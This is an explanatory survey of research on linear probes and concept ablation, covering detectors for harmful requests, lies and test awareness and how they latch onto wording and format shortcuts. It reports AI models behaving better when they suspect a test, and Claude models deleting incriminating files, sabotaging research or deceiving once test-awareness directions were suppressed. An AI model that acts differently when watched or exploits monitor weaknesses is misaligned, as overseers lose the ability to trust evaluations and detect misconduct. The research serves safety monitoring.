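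This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model learns, but the direction is hard to interpret. The words in the training data that activated it most looked much like those for random directions. Automatic descriptions of it mostly mentioned formatting and the boundaries of sequences. An auditor who relied on such examples would probably have overlooked it.

The penalty changed how the model used information about sycophancy without erasing it. After training, the original direction was slightly worse at detecting sycophancy (its AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931), but a newly trained linear probe still detected it perfectly. The sycophancy score is harder to interpret, since a model that corrects a wrong answer when challenged also gets a higher score.

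### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes unwanted directions from the activations while the model trains. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. If $v$ is a direction of length one, the ablation replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v .$$

With $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(0.6,0.8)$, the model has an activation of 5 along $v$, and removing this component gives $h'=(0,0)$. The vector $h=(4,-3)$ is at right angles to $v$, so it stays the same. Because the model can't use the concept to fit the training data, it should find another way to fit the data.

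One test used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablation reduced such answers about tenfold without changing the training data or lowering performance on the training task. The method doesn't require examples of the unwanted behaviour, but someone must still recognise the unwanted concept among the candidate directions, as with the gender features in the profession classifier.

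A fixed ablation may not hold if training continues for long enough. Fel and colleagues analysed a simple linear network with an encoder $W$, a fixed projection $P$ that removes the concept's original direction, and an output layer $w$. Let $x_u$ be the unwanted input, $W_u$ the column of $W$ that reads it, and $\delta$ the slope of the loss with respect to the output. Gradient descent changes the column at the rate

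$$\dot W_u=-(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}(\delta\,x_u).$$

The average on the right is not zero as long as the unwanted input would help reduce the error. The network therefore immediately starts to encode this input again along $Pw$, a direction that the projection still allows and the output layer already uses. The old encoding stays frozen, so a probe that measures only the original direction would not detect the new one.

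The unwanted information can also remain in a form that no linear probe can detect. In Fel and colleagues' experiments with birds on land and water backgrounds, removing the linear information about the background left a trace in how the activations varied together. A nonlinear probe identified the background from this trace with an AUC of 0.842.

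## Probes for harmful requests, lying and test awareness

A linear probe, the simple classifier that reads information from activations, can also serve as a safety check. A developer trains one to recognise harmful requests or lies, then runs it on an assistant's activations while people use the assistant. This takes less compute than having a second language model read every conversation, and it may catch a lie that isn't apparent from the text. But like any classifier trained on labelled examples, a probe can learn a shortcut. Activations also encode a prompt's wording and layout, and if these separate the training examples as well as harmfulness or honesty does, the probe may learn them instead.

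### Harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes for harmful requests on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the last layer's activations at each prompt's last token. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

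The probes did much worse on harmful requests from other collections. A probe for Llama-3.1-70B, trained on a collection called ForbiddenQuestions, detected 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench, two standard sets of harmful prompts. It classified 94.6% of a new set of harmless instructions correctly, so it was labelling almost everything unfamiliar as harmless. Training on a different harmful collection helped somewhat, but the probes for the seven models still detected only 10.5–30.5% of HarmBench. Probes for larger models did no better than those for small ones.

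To see how much the wording alone could explain, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers that only count words and short word sequences (n-grams). Without access to any activations, these classifiers were 84–100% accurate on prompts from familiar collections, and mostly above 95%. High accuracy on familiar collections, the usual test, therefore isn't enough to establish that a probe detects harmfulness rather than wording. The comparison doesn't show that the probes rely on wording either, because the researchers ran it only on familiar collections, where two classifiers can get the same score from different cues.

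Controlled datasets gave more direct evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harmfulness should classify these rewrites as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to change their phrasing as well. The table shows results for probes whose harmless training prompts came from the Alpaca dataset.

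| Model and source of harmful prompts | Accuracy on familiar data | Innocent rewrites flagged as harmful | Flagged after paraphrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
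| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The content in the last two columns is harmless, and only the phrasing differs. The probes had evidently learned how requests in these collections are structured, which Wang and colleagues call instructional patterns. They had also learned trigger words, and wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

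Reading a different layer did not solve the problem. Even at the first layer, where a model has hardly begun to process the text, probes were 94–98% accurate on familiar data, as expected if individual words are enough. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the innocent rewrites.

The models themselves can recognise harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was safe, each model was right at least 96.5% of the time on both harmful and harmless collections. These were the original prompts, so the result doesn't show how the models would have judged the rewrites. The information is therefore available somewhere in the computation, but the probe's training data led it to learn an easier feature. In the same way, an image classifier can learn to recognise the grass in a photo instead of the animal.

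Accuracy exaggerates some of these failures because it depends on the score threshold above which a probe flags an input. If a probe's scores are all slightly lower on a new dataset, it can miss every harmful request and still rank them above the harmless ones. Measuring how well the probe ranks requests would show whether it only needs a new threshold or has learned the wrong thing.

### Training on instructions to lie

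Studies of lie detection mostly report the AUC, which here is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one. A value well below 0.5 means the probe usually scores honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

The most favourable result comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a model repeat simple factual statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so the probe had to rely on the instruction's effect on the activations, not on whether the statement turned out to be true. The probe reached AUCs above 0.96 in situations quite unlike its training data,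 such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

The probe transferred much better than the probes for harmful requests did. However, it also flagged some entirely honest answers, and later work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to ten deception datasets using Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model. The average AUC was 0.689, but it fell to 0.374 on a dataset that pressures models to deny facts they know. In one example from that dataset, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe flags true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

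They then looked for better instructions to train with. Of the four design choices they varied across 2,000 probes, the pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the subject of the factual statements accounted for 2.5%. They take this as a sign that the probes detect an intent to deceive, whatever the content. One would also see this result if each probe had picked up some peculiarity of its own instructions.

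The single probe that did best on held-out examples raised the average AUC by only 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing a separate probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797. Those probes came from a set of 16, each targeting one type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each.

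The larger gain is an upper limit, since they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The highest of 16 scores will usually beat a baseline even if all 16 probes are equally good. Two other tests suggest part of the gain is real. When they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the baseline in 12 of 16 cases. But it ranked in the top three in only 8, so the probes are less specialised than their names suggest.

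### Lies in character

Role-play makes lies harder for a probe to detect, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist says false things that fit the character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Half came from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the state in Orwell's *1984*. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

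Most of the eight published probes the researchers tested separated true answers from false ones well. But every false answer came with a prompt that set up a character, and every true answer came with the standard prompt, so a probe could separate them using differences in the prompt alone. The researchers therefore placed both answers to each question after the character's prompt and measured the AUC again.

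They also built three small datasets to find out what else the probes had learned. In each of them, a cue that usually accompanies truth accompanies falsehood instead:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains examples in which wrong answers earn points, so the model is more likely to produce the false answer than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, with no instruction to say so.
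- **Compliance.** The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives the AUC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The first row shows the type of probe Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced, and the last shows a new one by von Klinski and colleagues.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
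| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
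| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every older probe in the table falls below 0.5 on compliance, so each ranks an answer that breaks a formatting rule as more of a lie than a wrong sum. Compliance is a plausible shortcut because developers train assistants to be honest, so a lie usually breaks a rule too. The two are hard to separate without data designed for that purpose. This shortcut would also explain the Boeing example, in which the honest answer went against the spokesperson's instructions.

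The role-play results depend on a definition of lying that not everyone would accept, since an actor who says the earth is flat is not usually lying. Von Klinski and colleagues chose this definition because a false claim may harm a user who reads it, whatever the model's reason for making it. Natarajan and colleagues instead want a probe to ignore harmless role-play and react only to deception that matters. Whether the probe has failed depends on what its designers wanted, as it does for a classifier that uses the water to identify a waterbird.

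### Better training data

The last row of the table is good evidence that better data can fix a probe. Von Klinski and colleagues used simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols for their new probe. In a third of the examples, the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. The researchers supplied both the right and the wrong answer and labelled them by truth. The lie is the compliant answer here, and the models gave it more than 99% of the probability, so compliance and likelihood no longer predict the label.

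The perfect scores on those two cues follow almost directly from this design. The role-play score is more convincing, because the training data contained no characters. Across all three language models, the new probe's AUC in the role-play tests was at least 0.90. But the three small datasets must miss some shortcuts. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three datasets but only 0.17 with the shared character prompt.

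Spontaneous lies, which a model tells without being instructed to, pose a further problem because most training data consists of instructed lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds in Llama-3.1-70B. Probes trained on spontaneous lies were 98.0% accurate on instructed ones. In the other direction, accuracy was at most 89.3%, and a probe trained to name the type of lie identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that learns to find them also finds the more obvious traces of instructed lies. Alternatively, the noisier labels on the spontaneous lies may have kept the probe from relying on features specific to one setting.

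A probe can be right about one kind of lie and consistently wrong about another. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several types of probe on Mistral Small 3.1, then tested them on lies from other settings. At the deeper of two layers, an ordinary logistic probe had an AUC of 0.84 when the model had to convince someone of a falsehood about itself, such as being human, but only 0.13 when the model denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Reversing the probe's output would raise the second AUC to 0.87 but lower the first to 0.16. More complex probes had the same problem.

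The activations did contain information that these probes missed. Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether it had just been deceptive and trained a new probe on the activations that followed, using half of the examples from the dangerous-knowledge setting. The probe's AUC on the other half was 0.95. Natarajan and colleagues got at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets by training on part of the dataset itself. These scores show that something in the activations separates lies from honest answers within one dataset, but they don't show that the probes detect dishonesty, because Wang and colleagues' probes also did very well until the data changed.

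### Being tested as a cue

An assistant may behave well partly because a prompt looks like a test. If so, signs of testing are a shortcut cue for good behaviour, and safety tests will overestimate how well the assistant behaves in real use, much as ordinary test photos overestimate the accuracy of a classifier that relies on grass. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". A probe meant to detect this awareness may also rely on a shortcut.

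The shortcut in the probe is easier to demonstrate. Devbunova (2026, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*) points out that researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in layout as well as purpose. To separate the two, Devbunova had a language model rewrite real users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casually formatted test prompts. The table shows how often each probe classified the prompts as tests, based on activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

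| Training of the probe | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | Casual user requests | User requests in benchmark format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions and casual requests only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output depends entirely on the format of a request rather than its writing style. Rewriting users' requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on the output.

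The second row may not show a real fix, although it looks like one and Devbunova treats it as one. The probe was trained on examples of all four kinds of prompt, so it could simply have learned to recognise each kind. An opening line from a dialogue benchmark also contains little to indicate that it is a test. A stricter check would leave one kind of prompt out of the training data.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts that match in topic and style and differ only in whether they describe a real user or an evaluator. Each probe is a direction, computed as the average difference in activations within the pairs. In all six open models they studied, this direction separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo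 models, the AUC was below 0.5. The matched pairs make it less likely that format determines the direction, but the benchmark prompts and real conversations still differ in topic, style and length.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. A second language model rated 3,000 answers from each model on a scale from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for deliberately adapting to the test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers got a 0. A prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test (the correlations stayed below 0.19), and in most of the models random directions did about as well. However, because so few answers were rated above 0, there was little variation for even an accurate probe to predict.

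Steering changed what the models said. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, the average rating rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. A fourth model gave irregular results and many empty answers. The direction therefore affects whether a model talks about tests, but the experiment didn't measure whether the model behaves better or worse.

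In the Olmo models, the direction existed before any assistant training. It changed during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the first stage of that training, then stayed almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 between the later stages.

### Format and behaviour in 37 models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to classify transcripts of conversations as tests or real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 models did better than chance. On Devbunova's prompts, which vary format independently of purpose, the best AUC dropped to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, no better than guessing. Much of the apparent test awareness, in the models' own answers as well as in the probes, was recognition of benchmark formatting.

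Nayan and colleagues argue that the models nevertheless have an internal representation of being tested that doesn't depend on format. When they reworded a set of questions about whether the model was under oversight, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUC of at least 0.98. However, rewording a question doesn't change its subject, and the probe may be detecting that. Directions taken from separate contrasting prompts reached an AUC of at most 0.86 on these questions, which suggests that the 0.98 is partly specific to this dataset.

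To measure the effect on safety, they added different statements to 200 harmful requests and recorded how often 35 models complied. Average compliance was 18.0% with no added statement. It fell to 13.2% with a statement that a grader would assess the answer, as expected if models behave better when watched, but fell further, to 12.2%, with a statement that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical made almost no difference on average but raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B. Telling a model that it is being tested can therefore have the opposite effect to telling it that the situation is not real.

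Steering experiments support this. Nayan and colleagues changed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at three layers along a direction that distinguishes tests from deployment. Steering towards "deployment" lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, and steering towards "evaluation" raised it by about as much. Random directions had no such effect. In this model, the representation of a test is associated with worse behaviour.

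The researchers also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models. Only 1 of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant, so a high score on one measure does little to predict scores on most of the others. Models that were better at spotting test transcripts changed their behaviour less when the framing of a harmful request changed (correlation −0.79).

### What developers found when they suppressed it

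Developers have run similar experiments on their own models and describe them in system cards, the reports they publish with new releases. The most detailed account is in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic placed Claude in 100 invented situations that gave it a reason and an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence before an audit. Claude said it suspected a test in more than 80 of them and misbehaved in none.

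The researchers then suppressed 14 directions that might represent this suspicion, one at a time. Ten came from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation. Suppressing any of the 14 made Claude mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misbehaviour, usually in 5% or fewer of the situations and at most in 8–9%. Suppressing ten random autoencoder features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour.

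This is good evidence that something in those directions contributes to Claude's good behaviour, but the effect was small and depended on the test. In 50 situations that invited Claude to sabotage research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent (one or a few cases). In tests involving financial crime, it stayed at zero. Without steering, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the first set of situations and more than 40% of the sabotage tests. Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids misbehaviour partly, but not only, because it recognises tests.

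Two other explanations are possible. A direction labelled as test awareness may also encode some of the model's ethical judgement, although Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrasting sentences don't mention good or bad behaviour. Steering may also have impaired Claude's reasoning. In one example, Claude deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. The results with random features are evidence against the idea that any disturbance would impair its reasoning, but these particular directions still might.

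Later models showed similar kinds of effects. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes a passage from that model's system card reporting that suppression led to "modest increases" in some forms of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, suppression made the model more willing to go along with misuse by people but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The rise in deceptive behaviour was reportedly sharper in Claude Opus 4.7 than in any earlier model.

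These results seem to contradict those for Llama-3.1-8B, which became safer when Nayan and colleagues pushed it towards "deployment". But the models, directions and tests differ. A model may refuse to delete evidence if it treats the request as a trap, yet answer a dangerous question if it treats the question as an exercise. If so, whether test awareness makes a model look safer depends on the task.

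A test can lose its value when the cue is too obvious. In a system card passage quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic says it withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Claude had often recognised these as tests, so the company didn't trust the results to represent Claude's behaviour in real situations.

### Controls for a probe

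A text-only baseline is the easiest control to run. Developers can train a word counter on the same examples as the probe and test both on new data, which goes one step further than Wang and colleagues did. If the word counter fails on the new data and the probe succeeds, the activations have provided something that the wording alone does not.

Matched examples prevent only the shortcuts that the designer has thought of. To separate honesty from format, compliance and likelihood, the designer needs honest and deceptive answers in every combination of the other three, or 2⁴ = 16 kinds of example. Each further cue doubles that number, so full matching soon becomes impractical.

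Developers therefore also need to test the probe on formats and situations that were absent from its training data. For a working monitor, they should report both the AUC and the false alarm rate at the threshold they intend to use, because a probe that ranks prompts well can still flag most innocent requests in a new setting.

None of this shows whether the model uses what the probe reads. For that, researchers have to change the activations, and they need random directions of the same strength for comparison. Luikham steered Llama-3.1-70B away from deception in cases where it had spontaneously made something up. A direction derived from instructed lies turned 97% of these answers honest and one from spontaneous lies turned 86%. Random directions did so 35% of the time, so without this comparison the effect would have looked considerably larger than it was. (The percentages fit a total of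 only 29 cases.)

Nayan and colleagues ran the same harmless prompts under each of their conditions and found an average difference of 0.14 percentage points, so random variation in their set-up can't explain the changes in compliance. They also recommend checking that a steered model keeps its ordinary abilities, since a damaged model may stop lying only because it no longer answers coherently.

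The tokens where a probe best detects lies may not be the best source of directions for steering a model away from lying. In Luikham's experiments, probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted spontaneous lies with a balanced accuracy of only 53%, where guessing gives 50%, yet directions taken from that token were the most effective for steering. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its direction controls the behaviour.
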